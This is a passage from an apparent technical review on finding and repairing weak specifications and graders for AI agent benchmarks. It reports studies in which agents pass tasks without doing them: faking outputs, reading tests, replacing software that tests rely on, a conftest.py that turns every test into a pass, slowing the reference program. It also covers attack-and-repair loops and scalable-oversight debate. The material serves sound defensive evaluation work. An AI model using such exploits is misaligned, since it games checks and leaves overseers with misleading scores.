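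A tester can also arrange the task so that nobody has to interpret the result. Zhong and colleagues describe *ImpossibleBench* as using versions of tasks that have no honest solution, so every pass is an attack. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants known weaknesses in 89 terminal tasks and records whether an agent uses them. The count is reliable but covers only the planted weaknesses. Because the tester already knows about these, the benchmark is better for measuring an agent's willingness to cheat than for testing a specification.

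### Letting the attacker read the grader

An agent under evaluation usually can't see the grader's source code. Zhong and colleagues call an attacker in that position "blind", but in their attack-and-repair loop they gave the attacker read-only access to the source so that it could target particular checks.

In one KernelBench task, the grader calculates speed-up as the reference program's running time divided by the submission's, so a submission can raise its score by slowing the reference down. Source-reading attackers did this twice, in one case producing a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. None of the 49 blind attempts on the task found the weakness.

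Zhong and colleagues point out that the idea doesn't strictly require the source, because a blind attacker could have worked it out from the formula. The two counts also aren't a fair comparison of success rates, since the source-reading attackers faced a grader that changed after each repair. The blind attempts may well have passed in other ways, and an attacker with an easy way to pass has little reason to look for a harder one. On another KernelBench task with the same grading code, 76% of 49 blind attacks succeeded before any repairs.

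Zeng and colleagues compared the two kinds of access more broadly, on 102 terminal tasks from before any repairs. Three models attacked each task three times with only the task description, three times with descriptions of eight known kinds of attack, and three times with the grader's source. The table gives the percentage of attempts that a judge confirmed as successful attacks:

| Attacker | Task description only | With known attacks | With the grader's source |
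|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5 | 88.2 | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 | 23.2 | 83.3 |

The success rates are high partly because the selection included only tasks that a weaker model could already exploit. The differences between columns are more informative. Source access helped all three models and more than tripled Gemini's success rate, but the list of known attacks didn't help Gemini.

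The two kinds of help also expose different faults. All eight known attacks tamper with software that the grader relies on, which is a fault in how the specification is run more than in its rules. When Zeng and colleagues moved the grader into a separate sandbox, Opus 5's success rate with the known attacks fell from 95.4% to 18.3%, but its success rate with the source was still 96.1%. Some tampered files could still reach the sandbox, so not all of these successes came from faults in the rules. A tester who wants to examine the rules should still isolate the grader first, because the attacker may otherwise spend its attempts on the surrounding software.

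Source access also increased how much the loop found overall. In Zhong and colleagues' KernelBench runs, attackers without source access ran out of new attacks within two to five rounds, while those with access in the main run were still finding new ones when it ended after 14 rounds. Zeng and colleagues ran their loop on the terminal tasks with and without source access for its attacker, then had Opus 5 attack the repaired graders with access to the source. Opus 5 succeeded in 63.1% of attempts when the loop's attacker had read the source and 91.2% when it had not. Model fees for the loop, including repairs, averaged $1.45 per task with source access and $0.54 without it.

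A specifier looking for weaknesses should let the attacker read the grader. Blind attacks instead measure how likely an agent is to find a weakness under normal conditions.

### The audits of terminal-agent benchmarks

Bercovich and colleagues attacked five benchmarks: Terminal-Bench, Terminal-Bench 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Pro, OpenThoughts-TB-dev and SETA, a large collection of automatically generated tasks. All the attackers were blind. The team first made more than 40,000 attempts, using several models and several versions of the instruction, and found 395 tasks that an attacker seemed able to exploit. They then attacked those tasks more thoroughly and confirmed 331 of them.

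They sorted the 3,632 successful attacks into kinds, and one attack can belong to several. The most common were:

| Kind of attack | Runs |
|---|---|
| Passing the tests with work that does nothing useful | 2,243 |
| Supplying the expected output without computing it | 1,071 |
| Following the letter of the instructions but not their intent | 849 |
| Reading the tests or the answers | 529 |
| Replacing software that the tests rely on | 428 |
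| Using a method too simple for the task that happens to pass | 339 |

Many of these are trivial solutions fitted to a particular test. In one task, an agent had to write a script that diagnoses disks from their monitoring data. Its script ignored the data and gave each disk the report that the disk's name suggested. A fixed list of candidate solutions wouldn't include this script, because it depends on the disk names in this one task.

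Another task asked for a virtual display that supports three screen sizes. Attackers faked success in three separate ways, by imitating the installed software, the running process or the program that reports the sizes. Blocking one of these would leave the other two open, so the specifier can't infer the number of weaknesses from a single successful attack.

The three papers disagree about how many tasks attackers could exploit:

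| Paper | Tasks attacked | Exploitable | In SETA | In the other four | In Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues (April) | 1,860 | 331 (18%) | 241 | 90 | 14 of 89 |
| Zhong and colleagues (June) | 1,968 | 323 (16%) | 238 | 85 | 13 of 89 |
| Zeng and colleagues (October) | 1,860 | 409 (22%) | 238 | 171 | 47 of 89 |

The numbers of tasks attacked differ because some benchmarks overlap. One pair shares 88 tasks and another shares 20, and the total of 1,968 includes these 108 tasks twice. Without the duplicates, the total is 1,860. Zhong and colleagues removed duplicates from their 323 exploitable tasks but not from the total, so their 16% should be about 17%.

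The increase from 323 to 409 is harder to explain, and Zeng and colleagues give no reason. Both papers report the same 3,632 successful attacks, the same 4,848 passing runs and the same manual check of 49 tasks. All 86 additional tasks are outside SETA. Double counting can't account for them, because even with duplicates Bercovich and colleagues list only 107 exploitable tasks outside SETA, well short of the 171 needed to reach 409. A looser standard for the same runs doesn't seem to explain them either, since 409 is more than the 395 tasks that looked exploitable at the start. Perhaps Zeng and colleagues included later attacks or judged a wider set of runs, but that is a guess.

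The published breakdown supports the lower figure, about 17% or 18% of tasks. The choice matters a great deal for Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the papers report an exploitable share of either 15% or 53%. Either count includes only tasks on which these attackers succeeded without seeing the grader, so the true number of exploitable tasks could be higher.

### Exploitable and exploited

A specification that is too weak can be exploited no matter which agent is working to it, but it is exploited only when an agent finds and submits a solution that passes without doing the task. An adversarial search looks for any way to exploit the specification, while records of ordinary work show only the exploits that agents submitted.

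Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, break this down further. An evaluation *exposes* a shortcut if it puts within an agent's reach some information or control that could raise the score. The agent *exploits* the shortcut by using it. The score *misleads* if it then overstates the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure. They calculate the overstatement as

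G = S_exploit − S_intended,

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it.

These conditions do not always occur together. An agent may open a file of answers without using it, so the shortcut is exposed but the score is accurate. A score can also be misleading when nobody has tried to cheat. In WildClawBench, another agent benchmark, an empty submission received full marks, which makes G equal to 1.

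Shao and colleagues examined 2,385 recorded runs from 15 benchmarks. On Frontier Science, a set of research problems, they judged that 331 of 494 passing runs (67%) had benefited from a shortcut, usually finding the paper that contained the solution and copying it. On MLS-Bench Lite, a benchmark for machine-learning research, they found no such run among 139.

Despite that zero, Shao and colleagues found three kinds of weakness in the benchmark's rules when they constructed attacks on MLS-Bench tasks themselves. One task is to identify the causes and effects among a set of variables, but the order in which the data listed the variables revealed much of the answer. Using that order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639 without the causal reasoning the task was meant to test. The submitted code looked ordinary, so a reviewer who didn't know how the task generated its data could easily have missed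 the problem.

Scores from a benchmark like that may be accurate as long as agents overlook the weakness. Shao and colleagues warn that a stronger agent can discover a shortcut that earlier ones did not use, and they recommend repeating the audit whenever the tasks, the agents or the scoring change. A specifier therefore has reason to run the attacker again when a new model arrives, even if nobody has edited the specification.

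## Deciding whether a solution that passes is unwanted

Every search described so far, from the empty list to the source-reading attacker, returns work that passed, and someone then has to decide whether that work is unwanted. It may be a degenerate solution or a good one that nobody expected, like the alternative fix submitted in *SWE-Proof*. It may also differ from the expected answer only where the rules left a choice open on purpose.

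Mistaking a degenerate solution for a good one leaves the specification's weakness unfixed, while mistaking a good solution for a degenerate one leads to rules that reject correct work. The second mistake matters in practice because about half of the mutants that survived IronSpec's tests on real systems were false alarms.

An empty list is obviously wrong, but a solution that looks like proper work is harder to judge, because a weak specifier can't work out the right answer to compare it with.

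### Two answers to the same input

It helps to show the specifier two passing solutions and one input on which they differ. The specifier can then judge that difference instead of having to imagine everything a rule might allow.

Suppose a clinic wants its patient records sorted by age, youngest first. The specification requires ascending age and the same records as the input. Three patients have arrived, and two of them are 30:

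| Input, in order of arrival | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, 30 | Ben, 25 | Ben, 25 |
| Ben, 25 | Ana, 30 | Cal, 30 |
| Cal, 30 | Cal, 30 | Ana, 30 |

Both outputs pass. The specifier has to decide whether it matters who comes first when two patients are the same age, and can do so without reading a formula or knowing how to sort.

| Answer | What it means |
|---|---|
| Either order is fine | The rules are right to leave ties open, and both solutions are good |
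| Only A is right | The rules falsely accept B |
| Neither is right | Both solutions share a fault, such as putting the youngest first when the clinic wanted the oldest |
| I can't tell | Someone else has to answer |

Whether output B is unwanted depends on what the list is for. If staff call patients in from it, B is unfair to Ana, who arrived before Cal but is listed after him. If the clinic only wants to see the spread of ages, either order will do. Programmers call a sort "stable" if it keeps tied records in their original order, as A does. Someone reading "ascending age, same records" would have to think of ties without being prompted.

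The two solutions should differ in only one respect. If B had also lost a record, the specifier would reject it for that reason and the question about ties would never come up.

A specifier who can't tell which of two results is right can still learn that something is wrong. For example, the FrodoKEM routine described earlier packed the wrong number of bits at the larger sizes. A manager shown its output beside that of a correct routine couldn't read either one, but would know that at least one routine was wrong, because the standard allows only one result. The manager could then ask a cryptographer how many bits each coefficient should hold at that size. Answering that question is far less work for the cryptographer than reviewing the whole specification.

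The people who will rely on the work should help decide whether a passing solution is unwanted, because the specification's author may not be the best judge. IronFleet's developers didn't consider the gap in their specification a mistake, though it could have misled someone building an application on top of the system.

### Allowed results and wanted results

A tool can often determine whether the rules allow more than one result, but it can't determine whether they allow the results the specifier wants, because the rules don't include that information. The two questions are easy to confuse.

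*DafnyCert* mechanically checks whether a specification allows only one result. The tool writes a small routine that runs the program twice on the same input and asserts that the two results are equal. Dafny reasons about each call using only the called program's specification, not its code. It can therefore prove the assertion only if the specification forces a single result, meaning that the constraint solver's query for two different outputs has no solution.

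The proof fails for the clinic's rules, as it should, because of ties. It can also fail when the rules allow only one result. One specification in the study, for adding up neighbouring numbers in a list, fixed the length of the result and every entry in it. Dafny still didn't prove that the two lists were equal until someone added a hint to compare them entry by entry.

This check can't replace the specifier's judgement. For example, GPT-4 misread the request to "remove duplicates" in Lahiri's study, but *Intent Formalization* points out that either reading is reasonable. [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could become [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which drops any number that repeats. The table includes another choice, whether order matters.

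| What the specifier wants | What the rules require | Results allowed for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only values that occur once, in order | Only values that occur once, in order | [1, 3, 4] | One result, right |
| Only values that occur once, in order | One copy of each value, in order | [1, 2, 3, 4] | One result, wrong |
| One copy of each value, in any order | One copy of each value, in any order | All 24 orderings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 24 results, right |
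| One copy of each value, in order | One copy of each value, in any order | All 24 orderings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 24 results, 23 of them wrong |

The last two rows have identical rules, which are right for one specifier but too weak for the other. No analysis of the rules could show which specifier wrote them.

The second row is the dangerous one because its rules allow exactly one result. A search for two passing solutions that give different results will find nothing, and *DafnyCert* would call the specification strong. To catch this fault, the tester has to compare a passing solution with one that the rules reject. One way is to have several people or models write solutions from the English request without seeing the formal rules, then look for inputs on which the solutions differ. Some writers will probably read "remove duplicates" the other way, and the specifier can then choose between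 [1, 2, 3, 4] and [1, 3, 4].

### Confirming proposed test cases

TiCoder, a research tool from Microsoft and two universities, uses a language model to write candidate programs and tests from the user's English request. Each test consists of an input and a proposed output. The tool runs every program on every test, picks the most informative test and asks the user whether its proposed output is right. It then discards the programs that conflict with the answer.

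The most informative test is the one that splits the candidates most evenly. If p programs pass a test and f programs fail it, the test scores

min(p, f) ÷ max(p, f).

With ten candidates, a test that five pass scores 1, and one that nine pass scores 0.11. If all ten behave alike, the score is 0 because the user's answer couldn't separate them. The user can also answer "undefined", which means the input should never occur.

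*Intent Formalization* gives an example in which a user wants the elements that two lists share. The user accepts [2, 3] for the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], but rejects [2, 2] for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. By rejecting [2, 2], the user decides that repeats don't count, without writing a rule about them.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested this on 15 programmers, most from universities and the rest from industry. Each did three short tasks, using a different assistant for each. In every task, the participant had to find the one correct program among five. One assistant showed all five programs. Another first asked the participant to confirm or reject two proposed tests, and removed the programs that conflicted with the answers. The third showed the inputs of the same two tests and asked the participant to supply the outputs.

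| Assistant | Tasks answered correctly | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the programs only | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Asks for a yes or no on each test | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Asks for the output of each test | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the improvement to 64% and the differences in time were not. Part of the gain may come from having fewer programs to read, since the tool removed one or two of the five whenever the participant answered its questions correctly.

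In one task, supplying the correct output was harder than confirming it. The program had to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that was missing from a sorted list, so the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] is 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues note that people might not have caught the error if the assistant had proposed 3. In another task, everyone rejected both of the proposed tests, which were wrong, but those errors were easier to see. A string with a capital letter had supposedly passed a check for lower-case letters.

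This risk is serious when a weak specifier is asked to confirm a model's proposals, because such proposals are often wrong. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), the first paper on TiCoder, reports that the first test the tool proposed matched the intent for 61% of the problems in one benchmark and 73% in another. Today's models would presumably do better, but wrong proposals on edge cases are still the hardest to notice. Showing the specifier two rival answers without saying which one a model prefers would avoid steering them towards either.

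A wrong answer from the user also makes the tool discard every program that conflicts with that answer, including all the correct ones. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential that users can skip a question.

TiCoder's questions are also limited when a task has several right answers, because once the user confirms an output, the tool removes every program that returns anything else. Confirming output A for the clinic would remove a program that returns output B, even if the clinic doesn't care about ties. To avoid this, the specifier needs to be able to answer that either output is acceptable.

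Fakhoury and colleagues also ran TiCoder on larger benchmarks, with a correct program answering in place of the user. The top-ranked programs from OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 48% of 427 short Python problems before any questions, 68% after one question and 82% after five. The researchers describe these results as an upper bound, because real users make mistakes or can't answer some questions, such as one about the 100th prime number. A weak specifier would have the same trouble. The study's 15 participants could all program, so it doesn't show how someone without that skill would do.

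The best way to use a person's attention is still unsettled. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) suggests comparing two approaches, asking a person a few targeted questions and having them approve every test, to see how many errors the extra interruptions prevent.

### Which examples to show

Model finders such as Alloy produce examples automatically, but the choice of example is usually arbitrary. Researchers have proposed rules for choosing, such as picking the smallest example that shows the problem. In *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output*, Danas, Nelson and colleagues tested whether such rules help students in a university logic course.

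The students had specified a scheme for freeing unused computer memory. The scheme counts the references to each item and frees the item when the count reaches zero. It fails when items refer to each other in a loop, because their counts never reach zero. The students saw examples of this failure and had to write a rule that excluded loops of any length.

| Examples shown | Students | Gave up and went back to ordinary Alloy | Wrote a correct rule | Excluded only items that refer to themselves | Made an irrelevant change |
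|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 35 | 28 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Largest | 25 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The smallest example of a loop is an item that refers to itself, and three of the seven students who kept working with the smallest examples wrote a rule that banned only self-reference. The largest examples also contained longer loops, but the self-references stood out in the diagrams. Nobody measured how well students did with ordinary Alloy, so the experiment doesn't show that arbitrary examples are better, but it does show that a person can understand an example perfectly and still draw too narrow a conclusion from it. A tester who finds several differences of the same kind should show the specifier a short one and at least one that is longer or differently shaped.

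Danas and colleagues also asked people recruited online to identify the rule that forbade a given situation. The rules were in English, and the tool highlighted the relevant ones. In one puzzle it highlighted a single rule, and 21 of 46 people still chose another, even though they had already done reasonably well in a training phase. It may therefore be unwise to expect a specifier who has judged a case to also say which rule is at fault.

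The same research group later tried labelled pairs and sets of examples. In *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output*, Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022) recruited 848 people online and then excluded those who didn't engage with the task. Participants studied about a dozen diagrams that obeyed or broke a hidden set of rules, then judged whether eight new diagrams were valid.

There were three sets of rules, two about imaginary creatures at a meal and one about space travel. Some participants saw only valid diagrams. For others, a third of the diagrams were invalid and labelled as such, each breaking exactly one rule. When people saw one diagram at a time, their average scores on the first test were:

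| Rules | Valid examples only | With labelled invalid examples |
|---|---|---|
| Family dinner | 69% | 84% |
| Feeding ritual | 69% | 77% |
| Space travel | 72% | 76% |

Only the family dinner result was statistically significant. Showing three or six valid diagrams side by side made no difference. This suggests that a specifier learns more from a rejected solution next to an accepted one than from a long list of accepted ones.

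Dyer and colleagues also let some people switch between an invalid diagram and a nearly identical valid one, much like the paired comparison for the clinic. These people did worse than the control group on the feeding ritual, about the same on the family dinner, and better than any other group on space travel, although the differences there could have been chance. Space travel had the most complicated diagrams, so pairs may help most when the relevant detail is hard to find. In interviews with six students who knew Alloy, carefully chosen pairs sometimes helped them guess which rule applied in a complicated case.

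Concrete examples stop helping when they become too complicated. For a fourth set of rules, about the layout of a town, 29 online participants scored 45% on the first test and 55% on the second, where guessing would give 50%. No way of showing the examples made people noticeably better at picking the true rules from a list of eight.

The rules determined the labels in Dyer and colleagues' experiments. The participants had no wishes of their own to compare a specification with. They were learning what it allows, as were the capture-the-flag players in Siu and colleagues' study. None of these experiments showed people two passing solutions and asked which one they wanted. TiCoder comes closest, but its evidence is from one small study of programmers.

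### Inventing behaviour for a person to label

The same approach works when the specification is a trained model. In reinforcement learning, a "reward model" learns from people's judgements to score an agent's behaviour. It can overrate behaviour that nobody wanted, which the agent will then learn. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, which looks for such behaviour before any agent is trained on the scores.

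ReQueST generates imaginary behaviour in a simulation and asks a person to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral. It looks for four kinds:

- behaviour that the reward model scores very highly, which may be a false acceptance;
- behaviour that it scores very low, which tests whether it recognises danger;
- behaviour on which several copies of the reward model disagree;
- behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled before.

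The reward model then trains on the new labels and the cycle repeats.

An unrestricted search can produce behaviour so strange that nobody could label it. ReQueST therefore picks the behaviour τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures how useful a label would be, p(τ) is how likely the behaviour is under a model of the environment, and λ sets the balance. A high λ keeps the examples realistic. In a car-racing game, realistic examples worked best. In a simple navigation task the agent had to avoid a trap that it would rarely meet during training, and there the search needed the freedom to invent positions that the agent hadn't reached. An attacker's findings raise the same problem, since an exploit that the specifier can't follow is hard to judge even if it is real.

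In the navigation task, the reward model learned to recognise every unsafe position, and the resulting agent never entered the trap. Agents from the comparison methods failed 75% of the time. But a program that knew the correct labels replaced the person throughout, so these results don't measure human judgement.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used feedback from real people. The agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena and, in one version, avoid falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena so that a model could learn to simulate it. One contractor then spent eight hours scoring 500 clips of random simulated behaviour, drawing a curve to show how good each moment was. In a second round, a contractor spent two hours scoring 200 clips that the reward model had rated especially high or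 low.

The trained agent collected two of the three apples on average, and training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than standard reinforcement learning. That comparison covers the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the two hours on extreme clips contributed. Rahtz and colleagues state that the method assumes a person can recognise when behaviour is unsafe or about to become so. A weak specifier who can see an agent fall off a cliff may not be able to recognise an equivalent failure in a cryptographic routine, however well the clip is chosen.

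### Using a model as the judge

An attacker can produce thousands of passing solutions, so testers often use a language model to judge which are unwanted. The judge can wrongly classify honest work as an attack, or accept worthless work, as Gaia2's judge did. The manual check of Zeng and colleagues' judge covered only the first kind of error.

A judge less capable than the solver has the same difficulty as a weak specifier. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two models argue for different answers and the judge chooses between them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues tested this on questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48% without help to 76%, and that of human judges from 60% to 88%.

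Those judges lacked information, but a weak specifier often lacks skill. Kenton and colleagues tested both situations in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), where weaker models judged stronger ones on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. Debate again helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, the results were mixed, and the judge sometimes did no better than when it answered alone. Judges did consistently better with debate than when a single model argued for an answer that the experimenters had assigned at random, right or wrong. A judge that reads only the attacker's account of its work is in a similar position to a judge who hears that single model, because nobody is arguing the other side.

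This evidence suggests that debate should be most useful when the answer is in a document that the specifier hasn't read. One model could argue that FrodoKEM packs two bits at every size, another could quote the line of the standard that gives a different number, and the manager could look it up. Both experiments used questions with known answers, so neither tested whether a judge can tell a degenerate solution from something the rules left open on purpose. A debate over the clinic's two lists would also push the judge to pick a winner when either list might be acceptable.

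A tester can rely less on a model's judgment by requiring any model that labels a solution degenerate to supply an input and a rival solution that also passes but gives a different output on that input. The tester can then run both solutions to check that they pass the grader and that their outputs differ. Someone must still decide whether the difference matters, and a person who will use the work may be better placed to do so than a model that has only the written request.

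## Repairing the rules without shutting out good solutions

When a passing solution turns out to be unwanted, the specifier can forbid that solution, add the missing requirement, or change which parts of the grader the submitted work can affect.

Suppose the sorting rule that checks only order has accepted the empty list. We could forbid that solution by adding "the output must not be empty", but the rule would still accept [0] and [1, 42, 100], and it would wrongly reject the empty list when the input is empty. If we instead add the missing requirement, that the output contain the same items as the input, the rule rejects all the wrong lists and accepts the right one.

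A careless grader can still undermine that requirement. Suppose it gives the program a list, waits for the output, and then compares the output with the list. The program can delete everything from the list it received and return nothing. The output is in order and has the same items as the input, which is now empty. No further rule about sorting will help, but the grader can keep its own copy of the input. (One published attack on KernelBench did much the same. The submission overwrote its input with zeros, so the reference program also ran on zeros and agreed with it.)

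The same three repairs apply to the grader in a task that Zhong and colleagues describe. The task was to make a Linux service wait for its data partition before starting. The grader searched the service's configuration file for the necessary line, and an agent passed by adding that line as a comment, which has no effect.

| Repair | Sorting | Linux service | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
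| Forbid the solution | The output must not be empty | The line must not be a comment | [0]; the line in a part of the file where it has no effect |
| Add the missing requirement | The output has the same items as the input | The running system lists the partition among the service's dependencies | A program that empties its input; a fake version of the command that lists dependencies |
| Protect the grader | The grader compares the output with its own copy of the input | The grader uses its own copy of that command | Anything the rules themselves still allow |

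Forbidding one unwanted solution tends to leave others available, because the ban removes only that output or a few similar ones. The earlier rule about order, length and total accepted 63 wrong lists for [1, 6, 7, 2]. Banning [4, 4, 4, 4] leaves 62, while requiring the output to contain the same items as the input leaves none. An attacker that can read the grader will also read the ban and try something else.

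SWE-bench's grader had a flaw of this kind. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a nine-line `conftest.py` file that the test software loads automatically and that changes every test result to a pass. Banning files with that name would still leave the grader relying on results from an environment that the submission controls. The training setup in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead moves each submitted change into a separate environment for grading, without the other changes the agent made to its original environment.

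A weak specifier may not know what requirement is missing. It can help to say what is wrong with the bad solution rather than describe it. If a program returns an empty list, for example, the complaint "it's empty" leads to a ban on empty lists, whereas "my numbers are gone" leads to a rule about which items the output must contain.

### The attack-and-repair loop

In the June 2026 version of the loop, an attacker looks for a way to pass, and a second model, the fixer, edits a copy of the grader to block it. A third model, the solver, then attempts the task honestly. If the solver passes, the edit stays. Otherwise the loop discards the edit and gives the fixer a record of the failure. The next attack targets the repaired grader.

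The October version, by Zeng and colleagues, starts by moving the grader into its own sandbox. The fixer can edit the grader, the agent's working environment, and the list of files that pass from the agent to the grader, but not the task instructions. Each edit must then pass three checks:

- **Review of the patch.** A model compares the grader before and after the edit. It blocks edits that hide the tests, remove a real check without replacing it, add a check that can't fail, or demand more numerical precision than the benchmark does.
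- **Replay of known good solutions.** The repaired grader must accept every solution in a stored collection. The collection starts with the reference solution and honest runs by weaker models.
- **A fresh attempt.** A solver gets only the original instructions, without the reference solution or the grader's source, and has to pass.

The review is meant to catch repairs that weaken the specification, since good solutions would still pass replay after such a repair. Replay catches repairs that reject kinds of good work already in the collection, and the fresh attempt can catch those that reject new kinds.

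One task was to write a command-line program that classifies images. In the first round, the fixer added checks against programs that looked up the answer from the file name. It also had only the expected outputs sent to the grader, instead of the whole working folder. All 11 stored solutions passed. The fresh solver then wrote a program that depended on a helper file, `cli_tool.py`. The program failed because that file was not sent to the grader, and the loop rejected the patch. On its next try, the fixer kept the new checks and added `cli_tool.py` to the list of files to send. The 11 stored solutions and another fresh attempt then passed.

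Like a ban on a single attack, that second patch is too specific. It permits one file name, so an honest solver that called its helper something else could presumably still fail. Allowing any ordinary source file in the folder would accept more honest solutions, but might let some attacks back in.

Later additions to the stored collection also need checking. Zeng and colleagues screened the initial collection for cheating, but the only conditions they describe for adding later solutions are a passing grade and a successful replay. If a fresh solver took a shortcut without being asked to, its run could enter the collection, and any patch that blocked that shortcut would then fail the replay. A specifier who can't recognise good work should have someone else check the additions.

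### The effect of removing the checks

Zeng and colleagues ran the loop on 102 terminal tasks with each check removed in turn, then with all three removed. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the one in the loop, made three honest attempts and three attacks of each kind on every task. The table shows the percentage that succeeded:

| Grader | Honest attempts | Blind attacks | Attacks with the grader's source |
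|---|---|---|---|
| In its own sandbox, no repairs | 94.4 | 30.1 | 96.1 |
| Repaired, all three checks | 91.2 | 12.1 | 63.1 |
| Repaired, no patch review | 93.5 | 13.7 | 66.3 |
| Repaired, no replay | 87.6 | 9.5 | 65.7 |
| Repaired, no fresh attempt | 91.5 | 9.8 | 73.2 |
| Repaired, no checks | 71.2 | 7.5 | 57.5 |

Removing any single check lowered honest success by at most four points, while removing all of them lowered it by 20, so the remaining checks seem to compensate when one is missing. Each figure comes from about 300 attempts, so differences of two or three points could be chance. The image-classifier case shows what the fresh attempt can catch, but not that it often catches something replay would miss, since removing it did not lower honest success at all. Zeng and colleagues do not explain why attacks with the source succeeded ten points more often without the fresh attempt.

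Attacks succeeded in 57.5% of attempts without the checks and 63.1% with them (last column), but the lower rate may come from graders that reject everything, including honest work. The loss of honest work was concentrated in certain tasks. The published rates imply that no honest attempt passed on 27 of the 102 tasks without the checks, compared with 2 when all three were in place. If those 27 graders rejected everything, they also stopped every attack, and attacks succeeded in about 78% of attempts on the other 75 tasks. The same calculation with the checks gives about 64% on the other 100 tasks.

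The trade-off also affects how likely a passing submission is to be honest. Suppose a grader receives 100 honest submissions and 100 attacks from agents that have read its source. With the checks, 91 honest submissions and 63 attacks pass, so attacks make up 41% of the passes. Without the checks, 71 honest submissions and about 58 attacks pass, and the share rises to 45%. With blind attackers, the checks instead increase the share of passes that are attacks, from about 10% to 12%.

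A specifier with one important task should keep the checks, because without them there was roughly a one-in-four chance of a grader that no honest attempt could pass. Someone with thousands of training tasks could drop the checks and discard every task that honest solvers can't pass, but attacks may succeed more often on the tasks that remain. Model fees were also higher without the checks, averaging $2.08 per task compared with $1.45 with them.

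### Repeated search and a single repair

A simpler approach is to collect many attacks first and then repair the grader once. Zeng and colleagues tested this by making up to 45 attacks on each isolated grader, keeping up to 15 that succeeded, and asking the fixer for one repair that dealt with them all.

They report that attacks with the source then succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, against 63.1% for the loop. However, the 72.5% comes from a single repair without checks, while the loop had all three. The like-for-like figure for a single repair with checks is 83.3%:

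| Method | Checks | Honest attempts passed | Attacks with the source passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single repair | None | 83.0% | 72.5% |
| Single repair | All | 93.8% | 83.3% |
| Repeated search | None | 71.2% | 57.5% |
| Repeated search | All | 91.2% | 63.1% |

Repeated search did better than the single repair by 20 points with the checks and by 15 without them. It also cost about six times as much as the single repair's $0.24 per task, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in computing limits how much of the gain they can attribute to repetition. The loop's early results partly address this concern. After two rounds, with at most six attack attempts per task, the attack success rate had fallen to 76.8%, which is lower than the single repair achieved with checks.

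One task suggests why repetition helps. The task was to correct Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, and the original grader let submitted tests replace the real ones. Both methods fixed that by adding tests that the submission couldn't replace. In the loop, the next attacker disabled a function in another library that the new tests used to compare numbers. The fixer wrote its own comparison function, the attacker overwrote that too, and the fixer moved the comparisons directly into the tests. Later attackers made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests or exited early, and the fixer made another repair each time.

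The single repair still relied on the outside comparison function. An attacker of the original grader had little reason to tamper with that function when it could simply replace the tests. Given the source code of both finished graders, Opus 5 succeeded in all three attacks on the single repair and in none of the three on the loop's version.

### Replaying only one good solution

In their June work on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues saved time by replaying the reference solution instead of using a fresh solver. The task instructions demonstrate `load_inline`, a standard function for compiling custom graphics code, but the fixer's defences broke it. The reference solution never calls that function, so it still passed and the loop accepted the defences.

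All the tasks in this run used the same kind of grader, so the team measured the results on one task. The table gives the percentage of submissions that passed. "Relaxed" means the fixer later loosened the defences that were too strict.

| Grader | Honest, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Honest, Claude Opus 4.7 | Blind attacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98 | 90 | 76 |
| Round 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
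| Round 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 11 | 94 | 22 | 0 |
| Round 13 (final) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 5, relaxed | 98 | 92 | 61 |
| Round 13, relaxed | 98 | 92 | 0 |

Anyone watching only the attack rate would have thought the grader was finished by round 5, when it accepted no honest work at all.

The recovery in round 11 was accidental. The fixer was copying defences from a pool shared between tasks, happened to test them with a small `load_inline` program, and narrowed the defence that broke the program. Over the next two rounds, it copied the broad version back in from other tasks. A `load_inline` solution in the replay collection would have prevented the broad version from returning, because every later patch would have had to accept that solution.

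A second faulty defence explains why Opus did so much worse than Gemini in round 11. The grader ran each timed trial in a new thread, which broke programs that set up their own connection to Nvidia's matrix library, as Opus's usually did. Programs that went through PyTorch, as Gemini's did, were unaffected. A collection of good solutions from one model can therefore leave out an entire legitimate approach.

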